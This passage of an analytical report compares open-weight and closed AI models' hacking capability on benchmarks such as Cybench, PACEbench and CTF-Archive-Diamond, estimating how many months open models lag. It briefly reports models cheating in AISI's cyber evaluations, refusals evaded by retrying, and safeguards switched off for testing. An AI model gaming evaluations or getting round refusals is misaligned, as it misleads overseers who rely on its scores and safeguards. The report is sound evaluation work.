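R1-0528's lead is also weaker than it looks, because the laboratory did not test the strongest closed models of the time. It tested OpenAI's o4-mini but not the larger o3, released in April 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had solved nine more challenges than Flash on AIRTBench. It also ran Claude Sonnet 4 without its reasoning ("thinking") mode, whereas R1-0528 always uses reasoning.

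Chance also affects the scores. At a 25% success rate, the number of tasks solved in one run over 40 tasks has a standard deviation of up to about 2.7. If R1-0528 had solved three fewer tasks, it would only have matched GPT-4o, a model six months older, so a single run per task cannot distinguish a six-month lag from none.

The laboratory also quizzed the models on security knowledge and found almost no gap. On CyberMetric, a set of 10,000 questions, Llama 3.1 405B answered 88.8% correctly and o4-mini 90.3%. On Cybench, Llama solved one task and o4-mini solved nine. The older open-weight models knew much of the textbook material but could not use it to find and exploit a flaw over many steps.

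### Attacks on known flaws in 2026

The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes its Cybench results only in words. Models quickly solved tasks of low to medium difficulty but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They rarely recovered from errors, so they tended to succeed on the first try or not at all.

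For scores, the laboratory turned to PACEbench, which it had expanded to 32 test environments. The targets contain real, publicly documented software flaws known as CVEs, and the model still has to retrieve a flag. PACEbench has four parts:

- 17 tasks with one vulnerable machine;
- 7 with several machines, some of them harmless in most cases;
- 5 in which the model must use one machine to reach another;
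- 3 in which a firewall protects a vulnerable website.

The parts count for 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the overall score. Each model had up to five attempts per task, with a limit of 80 steps for the single-machine tasks and 150 for the others.

| Model | Group | Single-machine tasks solved (of 17) | Overall score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 10 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 7 | 0.280 |
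| Qwen3-Max | Closed | 6 | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 (ByteDance) | Closed | 6 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | Open-weight | 7 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 8 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | Open-weight | 6 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B (ByteDance) | Open-weight | 5 | 0.075 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025 version) | Open-weight | 4 | 0.063 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Closed | 1 | 0.012 |

GLM-4.7 matched GPT-5.2 on single machines but fell behind when it had to find the vulnerable machine among several. It scored 0.21 on that part, against 0.37 for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kimi K2 scored 0.05. No model completed the hardest chain of attacks.

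The laboratory writes that no model got past a firewall, but its table gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 credit for one of the three firewall tasks each. Each task is worth 0.2 / 3 = 0.067 points, more than Kimi K2's total score. If the text is correct, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score falls to 0.268 and GPT-5.2's to 0.213, while GLM-4.7's stays at 0.166. GLM-4.7 would then have 62% of the best closed score instead of 50%.

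The open-weight models were behind on either reading. When the laboratory stopped testing on 31 January 2026, none of the open-weight models in the table had matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. That suggests a lag of at least four months, unless an untested open-weight model had already caught up. The laboratory tested the September version of Kimi K2 but not Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. Matching GLM-4.7 to Gemini 3 Pro, also released in November 2025, would give a shorter lag, but Gemini 3 Pro was far from the best closed model on this test.

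### From Llama to the Chinese models

The studies also show Chinese developers replacing Meta as the leaders in open-weight models. The two 2024 benchmark papers reported results for Llama and Mixtral but no Chinese models, while Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2026 PACEbench table includes no Llama models.

The change happened between July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, and January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. On AIRTBench, R1 solved 29 challenges, Llama 4 Scout solved 7, and Llama 3.3 70B solved none. In the laboratory's 2025 Cybench runs, R1-0528 solved 10 tasks, the best Llama model solved 3, and Mistral Small 3.1, the newest Mistral model tested, solved 2. Dawson and colleagues tested only the Scout version of Llama 4, so the AIRTBench comparison does not cover Meta's whole 2025 line.

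Training models to reason appears to explain more of the change than where the models came from. Without such training, the families were about even, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each solving 3 Cybench tasks and DeepSeek V3-0324 solving 4. Qwen3-32B solved 7 tasks with its thinking mode on and 2 with it off. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same switch changed the score only from 8 to 9.

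Reasoning alone did not guarantee a high score. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, also a reasoning model, solved 2 of the 70 AIRTBench challenges, fewer than Llama 4 Scout. DeepSeek accounted for most of the early Chinese lead in these tests, and Qwen3, GLM and MiniMax later added to it.

### Weaknesses of the evidence

The scaffold and settings can change a score as much as several months of progress. On the same set of Cybench tasks, Llama 3.1 405B solved three in the Stanford tests and one in the Shanghai tests. None of the studies tuned its scaffold to each model, so a low score may reflect a poor fit between model and scaffold. Dawson and colleagues say their scaffold is a baseline and may not be the best one for their challenges.

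A related problem is that tight message limits can make open-weight models look worse than they are. In AIRTBench, successful runs by both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 took 26 messages on average. The challenges differ from Cybench's, but this average suggests that Shanghai's limit of 30 messages cut off some runs that would have succeeded. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) examines such a limit on a defensive test, in which models write rules for detecting attacks. The test's published limit of 70 messages gave a poor ranking of the leading models. With enough turns, open-weight models matched the strongest closed ones, and GLM-5.3-flash did so at less than a tenth of the cost.

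Refusals may have made the measured gap too small. In the 2024 Cybench tests, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the only models tested that declined some requests on ethical grounds. These closed models might have scored higher if a user had got past the refusals.

Memorization has become a bigger concern over time. In the original Cybench test, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet had training data ending in December 2023, and nearly half the tasks came out after that. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all of those models' successful runs were on the newer tasks. That check no longer works for newer models, because all 40 tasks are from 2024 or earlier and models trained in 2025 could have seen the published solutions. In Shanghai's setup, a model could also have searched for a solution online during the test. Both problems affect open-weight and closed models, but nobody has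 shown that they affect them equally.

Cybench is also saturated at the frontier. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task, according to *The AI Security Landscape* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

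## US government tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

CAISI published its first comparison of Chinese and American models in September 2025, when Cybench scores still differed among the leading models. It has since tested several of the strongest Chinese releases. Its 2025 hacking tests were Cybench and CVE-Bench, and the latter requires a model to exploit real, publicly documented software flaws. In 2026 it moved to CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is larger and harder.

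### Cybench and CVE-Bench in 2025

For its September evaluation, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks in several fields. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In December, CAISI added Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and put the scores in one table.

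| Model | Group | Release date (2025) | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 August | 73.5% | 65.6% |
| gpt-oss | Open-weight | 5 August | 49.5% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 22 May | 46.9% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open-weight | 6 November | 40.0% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open-weight | 21 August | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open-weight | 28 May | 35.5% | 36.0% |
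| DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | 20 January | 16.7% | 26.7% |

Compared with DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-5 solved 84% more Cybench tasks and Opus 4 solved 82% more CVE-Bench tasks, so "over 20%" was a cautious description of the hacking gap.

On Cybench, gpt-oss passed Opus 4 only 75 days after Anthropic released it. But gpt-oss led by just 2.6 points, or about one task out of 40, and it trailed Opus 4 by 24.5 points on CVE-Bench. By early November, more than five months after Opus 4's release, no open-weight model in the table had matched it on CVE-Bench.

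Two days after publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 24 points higher on Cybench. Open-weight models had matched Opus 4 soon after its release, but their lag behind GPT-5 had only just begun. Three months later, none of the open-weight models CAISI had tested was close to GPT-5. OpenAI built both gpt-oss and GPT-5, so some of the 24-point gap must reflect what the company chose to publish rather than what anyone knew how to build.

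Kimi K2 Thinking scored below every closed model in the table on both tests. The oldest of these, Opus 4, came out 168 days earlier, so Kimi's lag was at least five and a half months. The table includes no older closed models, so it sets no upper limit on the lag. The minimum lag is less certain on Cybench, where Kimi trailed Opus 4 by 6.9 points, or fewer than three tasks, than on CVE-Bench, where the gap was 16.2 points. CAISI gave no margins of error.

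Which open-weight model scored best also depended on the test. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss by 8.3 points on CVE-Bench but trailed it by 9.5 points on Cybench. CAISI concluded that Kimi had advanced the open-weight frontier but was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Kimi did not score higher than DeepSeek V3.1 on Cybench.

The lag would look different if the models were grouped by country instead of by openness. An American open-weight model caught up with Opus 4 on Cybench in two and a half months, while no Chinese model in the table had done so after five and a half months. The best Chinese score rose from 16.7% to 35.5% between January and May, but by only 4.5 points over the rest of the period. The best closed score rose by 26.6 points between May and August.

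### How CAISI ran the 2026 tests

According to the 2026 reports, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own cloud servers and reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. It used the settings that DeepSeek and Z.ai recommend, including the maximum amount of thinking.

For GLM-5.2, CAISI used the FP8 version of the weights, which stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16. This halves the memory the model needs but can make it slightly less accurate. CAISI chose FP8 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. To check that the model was working properly, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. This check would reveal a badly damaged model, but it might miss a fault that appears only when the model calls tools or works through a very long transcript, as it does in a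 CTF challenge.

All models used the same simple agent scaffold, the ReAct agent from AISI's Inspect software, with CAISI's usual limit of one million weighted tokens per CTF attempt. According to its May report, CAISI controlled scaffolds and budgets across its benchmarks to make scores comparable.

In the capability tests for the July report, CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, because a blocked request would otherwise count as a failure. All the models kept their refusal training, and CAISI tested no abliterated versions (models modified to remove refusals). The scores therefore compare what the models can do, but ordinary OpenAI and Anthropic customers would run into filters that CAISI did not.

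Refusals probably did not hold GLM-5.2 back either. It never refused in a separate test with 10 exploit-writing tasks. It refused most requests that explicitly stated a malicious purpose, but CTF challenges normally don't state one.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by about eight months. That estimate covers five fields and includes only one hacking test, CTF-Archive-Diamond. V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of the test's 285 challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5, 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 32% for GPT-5.4 mini.

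These scores alone show only that V4 Pro trailed closed models by more than two and a half months. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, about two and a half months before V4 Pro, and it scored 14 points higher. CAISI considered GPT-5 the closed model closest to V4 Pro overall, but GPT-5 has no published score on this set. GPT-5.4 mini's score can't be used to measure the lag because that model was never at the closed frontier.

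The 32% is an estimate because CAISI gave V4 Pro only some of the challenges and used IRT to predict its results on the rest. Suppose a model solves 40 of the 100 challenges it attempts, and other models' results show that the remaining 185 are harder. If each of those is 200 points above the model's ability, the formula gives it a 24% chance on each, or about 44 more solved challenges. Its estimated score on the full set is then 84 out of 285, or 30%, compared with 40% on the challenges it attempted.

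The correction is sensible, but its result depends on the ability score used. If CAISI filled in the missing challenges from V4 Pro's single score for all five fields, the model's mathematics and science results affected its CTF figure. They could have raised it, since V4 Pro roughly matched or beat Opus 4.6 on most of the mathematics and science tests but did much worse on hacking. CAISI did not publish the number of challenges V4 Pro attempted or a margin of error for the result.

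The eight-month estimate should not depend on the imputed 32%, because that score is an output of the fitting procedure, which uses the tasks each model attempted.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) finished testing it on 8 July. This time CAISI ran the full CTF set and published standard errors. The table combines these results with those from May.

| Model | Group | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Standard error | Report |
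|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 70.5% | 2.7 | July |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed, restricted | 65.6% | 2.8 | July |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 48.4% | 3.0 | July |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 46% | Not published | May |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 39.3% | 2.9 | July |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed | 32% | Not published | May |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 32% (imputed) | Not published | May |

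GLM-5.2 solved 112 challenges, about 21 more than the estimate for V4 Pro, and GPT-5.5 solved 201. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6, which was then a little over four months old, on a scale that combines the CTF results with ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, and older results from Cybench and CVE-Bench. On the CTF set alone, GLM-5.2 was 6.7 points below Opus 4.6.

The 6.7-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 is small enough that the two models could be equal. The July standard errors all fit the usual formula for a percentage, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), with *n* = 285, which gives 3.0 points for Opus 4.6's 46%. Combining this with GLM-5.2's 2.9 points gives a standard error for the difference of √(2.9² + 3.0²) = 4.2 points, so the gap is 1.6 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from GLM-5.2 being 1.5 points ahead to its being 15 points behind.

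But the calculation treats the scores as if they came from separate tests, when both models attempted the same challenges. Only the challenges that one model solved and the other failed help show which is better. Opus 4.6 solved about 19 more challenges than GLM-5.2. If their results differed on *D* challenges, the standard error of that lead is about √*D* challenges. If their results were independent, they would differ on about 140 challenges, which again makes the gap 19/√140 = 1.6 standard errors. If they differed on fewer than 94, the gap would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, 1.96 standard errors.

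CAISI has not published per-challenge results, so *D* is unknown. It is probably below 140, because some challenges are hard for every model and some are easy for every model. The CTF results are therefore consistent with a tie between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but a small lead for Opus 4.6 is more likely.

Closed models went from 46% with Opus 4.6 in February to 70.5% with GPT-5.5 in April, or about 10 points a month. If they had been improving at that pace before February, they would have passed 39.3% about three weeks before Opus 4.6 came out, which makes the lag about five months rather than four. This estimate is rough because the pace comes from only two models, built by different companies.

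The test set is too coarse to estimate a model's date to the month. Opus 4.8 scored only 2.4 points higher than the earlier Opus 4.6, which is well within the margin of error. GLM-5.2 scored 9.1 points lower than Opus 4.8, or 2.2 standard errors, so it was probably weaker.

GLM-5.2 could still be level with Opus 4.6 on the combined cyber scale if it did relatively better on the other tests, or if "similar" means only that the error bars overlap. The July table has no column for Opus 4.6, so outsiders cannot see its ExploitBench score or tell which explanation is right.

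### GLM-5.3 and the trend

In CAISI's next assessment, conducted jointly with AISI, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on preliminary cyber tests, which used exploit writing and simulated networks rather than CTF challenges.

Z.ai then announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks, Axios reported at the time. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months, The Straits Times reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

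| Model | Release | Closest closed model | Lag | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5 | 8 months | Five fields |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | Four fields |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Cyber |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | — | About 4 months | Cyber |

V4 Pro's eight-month lag covers all fields and GLM-5.2's four-month lag covers only hacking, so the two figures do not show that the lag halved between April and June. The estimated lag in overall ability fell from eight months to six, but the May report included abstract reasoning tests and the July table did not. The estimated hacking lags for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are about the same. Because the closed frontier advanced between June and August, a constant lag means that the Chinese models advanced at a similar speed.

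Four months before August is April 2026, the month of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which solved 70.5% and 65.6% of CTF-Archive-Diamond. For GLM-5.3 to match even the lower score, Z.ai would have had to improve on GLM-5.2's score by 26 points in about two months. A four-month cyber estimate does not require such a gain, because it can be based on other tests or on a trend line.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, reports that GLM-5.3 matched the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, a version of its capabilities index for hacking. That lag is two to three months longer than CAISI's estimate for the same model, but CAISI's own two figures for GLM-5.2 differ by two months.

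### Criticisms of the CAISI tests

The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, presented the first evaluation as a political victory. In the press release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study Chinese models. CAISI also describes itself as the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government, so it works closely with the American companies whose models it compares with Chinese ones.

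CAISI's figures are a better guide than the press release, and they don't appear to be skewed in one direction. In May, CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. In July, it reported that public attacks designed to hijack AI agents had never worked on GLM-5.2. It also put that model only about four months behind in hacking, a smaller gap than "trailing far behind" suggests. CAISI estimated a shorter lag for GLM-5.3 than Epoch AI did, although Epoch AI has no part in the US government's campaign. AISI, using its own tests, found GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models. AISI is also a government body and has worked with CAISI, so its agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than an unconnected group's would be.

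Outsiders can check the Chinese models' results on the public benchmarks by downloading the models and running the tests. But they would need the developers' permission to repeat the tests of GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview with the safeguards off.

A similar complaint applies to the choice of tests. CAISI says it fixed its suite before seeing V4 Pro's results, which rules out choosing tests because DeepSeek did badly on them, but a suite fixed in advance can still happen to favor one side. One chart in the May report is selective, showing the benchmarks DeepSeek published beside tests from CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lags. The eight-month estimate uses the whole suite, including the mathematics tests on which V4 Pro kept up with the American models, so the chart makes V4 Pro look worse than the estimate does.

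For hacking, the bias may run the other way, because the cyber scale that matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 contains no private tests. In July, CAISI called CTF-Archive-Diamond public, though some press accounts treated it as private. ExploitBench, Cybench and CVE-Bench are public too. In its May report, CAISI named only two benchmarks as held out from developers, the software test PortBench and a set of abstract puzzles. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. If open-weight models generally do better on public tests than on private ones, as the WeirdML team found, four months is more likely to be too short than too long.

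The test suite has also changed with each stage of testing. The published tables contain no model with scores on both Cybench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, so readers can't compare raw scores from 2025 with those from 2026. CAISI connects the two periods through item response theory (IRT), using models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. The May report based its overall scale on 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and the July report used 15 benchmarks and 35 models. The reports don't include the task-by-task results an outsider would need to redo the fit.

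Imputation affects only one CTF score, V4 Pro's 32%, and CAISI marked it as imputed in both reports. CAISI had no ExploitBench result for V4 Pro and left that entry blank instead of estimating it. The 32% is good enough to show that V4 Pro was far behind GPT-5.5, which solved more than twice as many challenges, but not that GLM-5.2 improved on V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 scored about 7 points higher, and the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points even if CAISI had measured V4 Pro on all 285 challenges.

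## UK government tests and the estimate of four to seven months

CAISI used public tests when it found that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking skill of a closed model four months older. AISI keeps its own hacking tasks private, so its results help show whether open-weight models do as well on challenges they are unlikely to have seen in training. In July 2026, AISI published its first analysis of the lag, concluding that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months.

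The analysis covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI picked them because each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight hacking model when it came out.

### Scores on the narrow tasks

The CTF-style part of the analysis uses the 70-task subset of AISI's narrow cyber tasks, with AISI's usual five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest hacking models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

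Each model made five attempts at each of 70 tasks, or 350 attempts in total. Chance adds a standard error of at most √(0.25/350), or 2.7 percentage points, to a model's average score. The match at expert level is less certain because the 8 expert tasks give only 40 attempts, so the standard error could be as high as 7.9 points. Two models whose true success rates differ by 10 points could still get similar scores on those tasks.

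The estimate is also coarse because the lag depends on when companies happened to release closed models. If GLM-5.2 had scored a little lower, its best match might have been GPT-5.2, from December, and its lag would have been six months instead of four.

AISI also ran the full suite of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times the usual budget, and GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro kept the same comparators. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the two models could have fallen behind their comparators at the larger budget. The check has limited power, though, because only about 8% of the narrow tasks needed 10 million tokens or more before any model solved them. The larger budget therefore adds few tasks that could separate two models.

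### Where the seven months come from

On narrow tasks alone, the lag was four to five months. The seven-month estimate comes from a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where the model must carry out a long attack. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months earlier.

AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges. A stalled attack is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the skill for the next step or may have it but be unable to keep a long plan going.

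On the range, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the strongest hacking models even when it came out. Closed models had therefore passed V4 Pro's level at least seven months before its release. The headline estimate of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 on both kinds of test, but it fits V4 Pro only on the narrow tasks.

A month before the analysis, Andrew Strait, a senior official at AISI, said publicly that open-source models might be only five to seven months behind. Figueiredo (2026) reported his estimate on 4 June in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, 12 days before the release of GLM-5.2, the model that produced the four-month result.

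### The earlier figure of six to ten months

AISI compares its 2026 result with a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On narrow tasks, the new estimate is four to five months, which is clearly shorter. Including the cyber range widens it to four to seven months, which overlaps the earlier estimate.

The 2025 figure comes from unpublished internal AISI tests. AISI does not name the models, the models they were compared with, or the number of tasks. It also does not explain whether the range of six to ten months reflects different models or different tests. AISI describes the 2025 testing as similar, but outsiders cannot check whether the two estimates used the same method.

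Public results from 2025 only partly fit the older figure. CAISI's CVE-Bench scores are consistent with a lag of six months or more, but on Cybench, gpt-oss beat Claude Opus 4 two and a half months after Opus 4's release. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, within the period AISI covered. If AISI tested it, the lag on AISI's private tasks was much longer than on Cybench.

### Refusals, tuning and cheating

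Refusals had little effect on the open-weight scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a narrow task, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past this by retrying a few times.

AISI did not tune its prompts, scaffolds or settings for the open-weight models, and it expects its scores to slightly underestimate their abilities. Someone who spent weeks adapting GLM-5.2 to hacking might get better results. Tuning would shorten the measured lag only if it helped the open-weight models more than the models they were compared with, which also ran in a simple scaffold.

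Some successes may not reflect hacking skill. On 21 July 2026, around the time of the lag analysis, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The effect on the lag depends on which models cheat more. If closed models cheated more, their scores would be more inflated and the true lag would be shorter than AISI's estimate.

### What the open-weight models cost

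GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were much cheaper to run than the closed models they matched. AISI compared the cost per task, using tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt, and the cost of a 100-million-token run on the cyber range.

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model | Closed cost divided by open-weight cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solved narrow task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
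| One solved narrow task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 | 45 |
| One range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 | 1.8 |
| One range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: about $1.19 | 71 |

The prices are the ones developers advertise for their own services. AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so its costs may have differed. The per-task figures cover only tasks that both models always solve, which are likely to be the easier ones.

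V4 Pro was 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 per token but only 45 times cheaper per solved task. This suggests that V4 Pro used about 60% more tokens to solve the same tasks, if the mix of input and output was similar in both tests. By the same reasoning, GLM-5.2 used about a quarter fewer tokens than Opus 4.6.

AISI gives every model the same number of tokens, so its lag estimate does not account for price. For the cost of one Opus 4.5 solution, a user could run V4 Pro about 45 times on a task of similar length. Repeated attempts help on tasks that a model solves only occasionally. A model that succeeds on 20% of independent attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten. The real gain would be smaller, because failures often share a cause and repetition does not help on tasks that the model cannot solve at all.

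### Whether the gap in ability shrank

A lag can get shorter in months while the gap in ability stays the same or grows. If closed models improve faster than before, a four-month lag represents a larger difference in ability than it used to. Judging whether the gap in ability has narrowed therefore requires a measure of how fast closed models improve, such as AISI's cyber time horizon.

A model's cyber time horizon is the length of hacking task, measured in a human expert's working time, that the model completes with an 80% success rate. AISI gives every narrow task an expert completion time, runs the models with 2.5 million tokens per task, and fits a curve of success against task length for each model. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve through the horizons of the best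 models at each date to estimate how long the horizon takes to double.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models emerged. The second estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. AISI derived a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's time horizons for software tasks.

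If the closed horizon doubles every *D* months, a model that trails by *L* months has a horizon equal to

2^(−*L*/*D*)

of the current closed horizon. With a lag of 4 months and a doubling time of 4.7 months, the result is 2^(−0.85), or 55%. An open-weight model with that lag could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

| Lag | Open-weight share of the closed horizon, 8-month doubling | Open-weight share of the closed horizon, 4.7-month doubling |
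|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 71% | 55% |
| 6 months | 59% | 41% |
| 7 months | 55% | 36% |
| 10 months | 42% | 23% |

Assuming a steady doubling time of 4.7 months, the open-weight models of 2025 had 23% to 41% of the closed models' horizon, and those of 2026 had 36% to 55%. The gap in ability shrank along with the lag, but the assumption guarantees this, because a shorter lag always means a higher share when the doubling time is constant.

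The result changes if each lag is paired with the doubling time that AISI was reporting at the time. With the 2025 lags and an 8-month doubling time, open-weight models had 42% to 59% of closed models' time horizon. With the 2026 lags and a 4.7-month doubling time, they had 36% to 55%. On this reading, the relative ability of open-weight models did not improve as the lag shortened, and it may have fallen slightly.

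A steady doubling time of 4.7 months is the better assumption for most of 2025 because that figure covers late 2024 onward, when most of the 2025 lag built up. The 8-month figure, which AISI presented as an upper bound, is based on a trend going back to early 2023, so it includes the slower progress before reasoning models. The slower pace matters mainly for the first open-weight models of 2025. A model released that January with a ten-month lag would have matched a closed model from March 2024, before the faster trend began.

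Even a 4.7-month doubling time may be too slow for 2026, though. AISI made that estimate in February, and in April both GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the trend. Both came out during the four months by which GLM-5.2 lagged Opus 4.6, so when GLM-5.2 was released in June, its horizon was probably less than 55% of the best closed model's.

The midpoint of the range fell from 8 months in 2025 to 5.5 months in 2026. The gap in ability would have stayed the same if the doubling time had fallen from 4.7 months to about 3.2 months (4.7 × 5.5/8). AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Its tasks are also too easy to measure the two models well. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

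The doubling time also changes with the token budget. For models of the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. The larger budget raised the estimated horizon for frontier models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. If the trend behind the 4.7-month doubling time were also 60% steeper, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months, and a lag of four to seven months would put open-weight models at 39% to 19% of the closed horizon. The closed models used for comparison did not change at the larger budget, so the lag in months is more reliable than any of these percentages.

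All the percentages are also indirect, because they combine a lag with a trend line. Nobody has published a measured cyber time horizon for GLM-5.2 or V4 Pro. AISI has fairly strong evidence that the lag in months got shorter on narrow tasks. Open-weight models also got closer in ability if closed models kept to the February 2026 trend, but GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview give good reason to doubt that they did.

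### Why AISI and CAISI date DeepSeek V4 Pro differently

AISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind closed models, and CAISI estimated eight. Most of the difference comes from what the two institutes measured. AISI's figure covers only narrow hacking tasks, while hacking makes up a fifth of CAISI's.

| Open-weight model | AISI, narrow tasks | AISI, cyber range | CAISI, hacking | CAISI, several fields |
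|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months (Opus 4.5) | At least 7 months (below Sonnet 4.5) | More than 2.5 months (CTF scores only) | 8 months (GPT-5) |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months (Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex) | Just under 7 months (Opus 4.5) | 4 months (Opus 4.6) | 6 months (GPT-5.2) |

GLM-5.2 provides the best check on this explanation because both institutes estimated its lag in hacking separately. CAISI (2026) matched it to Opus 4.6 on hacking, as AISI did on narrow tasks. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2's lag was two months longer across several fields than in hacking. V4 Pro shows a similar pattern, with a lag across several fields three months longer than AISI's estimate for narrow tasks.

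V4 Pro also did poorly on PortBench, CAISI's private software test, and weak fields of this kind pull down a combined score.

The two institutes also used different methods, but this explains little of the difference between their estimates. AISI looked for the closed model with the most similar results. When CAISI did the same, it got a lag of eight months, the same as from its trend lines.

CAISI's CTF results are consistent with a five-month lag. V4 Pro scored well below Opus 4.6, which fits AISI's finding that V4 Pro resembled the older Opus 4.5. The published CTF scores include neither Opus 4.5 nor GPT-5, so they don't show which of the two V4 Pro matches more closely.

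The lag also depends on the type of hacking test. V4 Pro trails by at least seven months on AISI's cyber range, which is closer to CAISI's eight months than to AISI's own five. The five-month figure is the better guide to how V4 Pro would do on a self-contained CTF challenge, while seven months or more is better for a long attack on a network, although it is based on fewer tests.

The agreement on GLM-5.2 also bears on the suspicion that public benchmarks overstate the abilities of open-weight models. If Z.ai had tuned GLM-5.2 to the public hacking tests, its lag should have been longer on AISI's private tasks than on CAISI's public ones, but both lags were four months. The matching is imprecise, however, and could miss a difference of a month or two.

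### AISI's tests since July 2026

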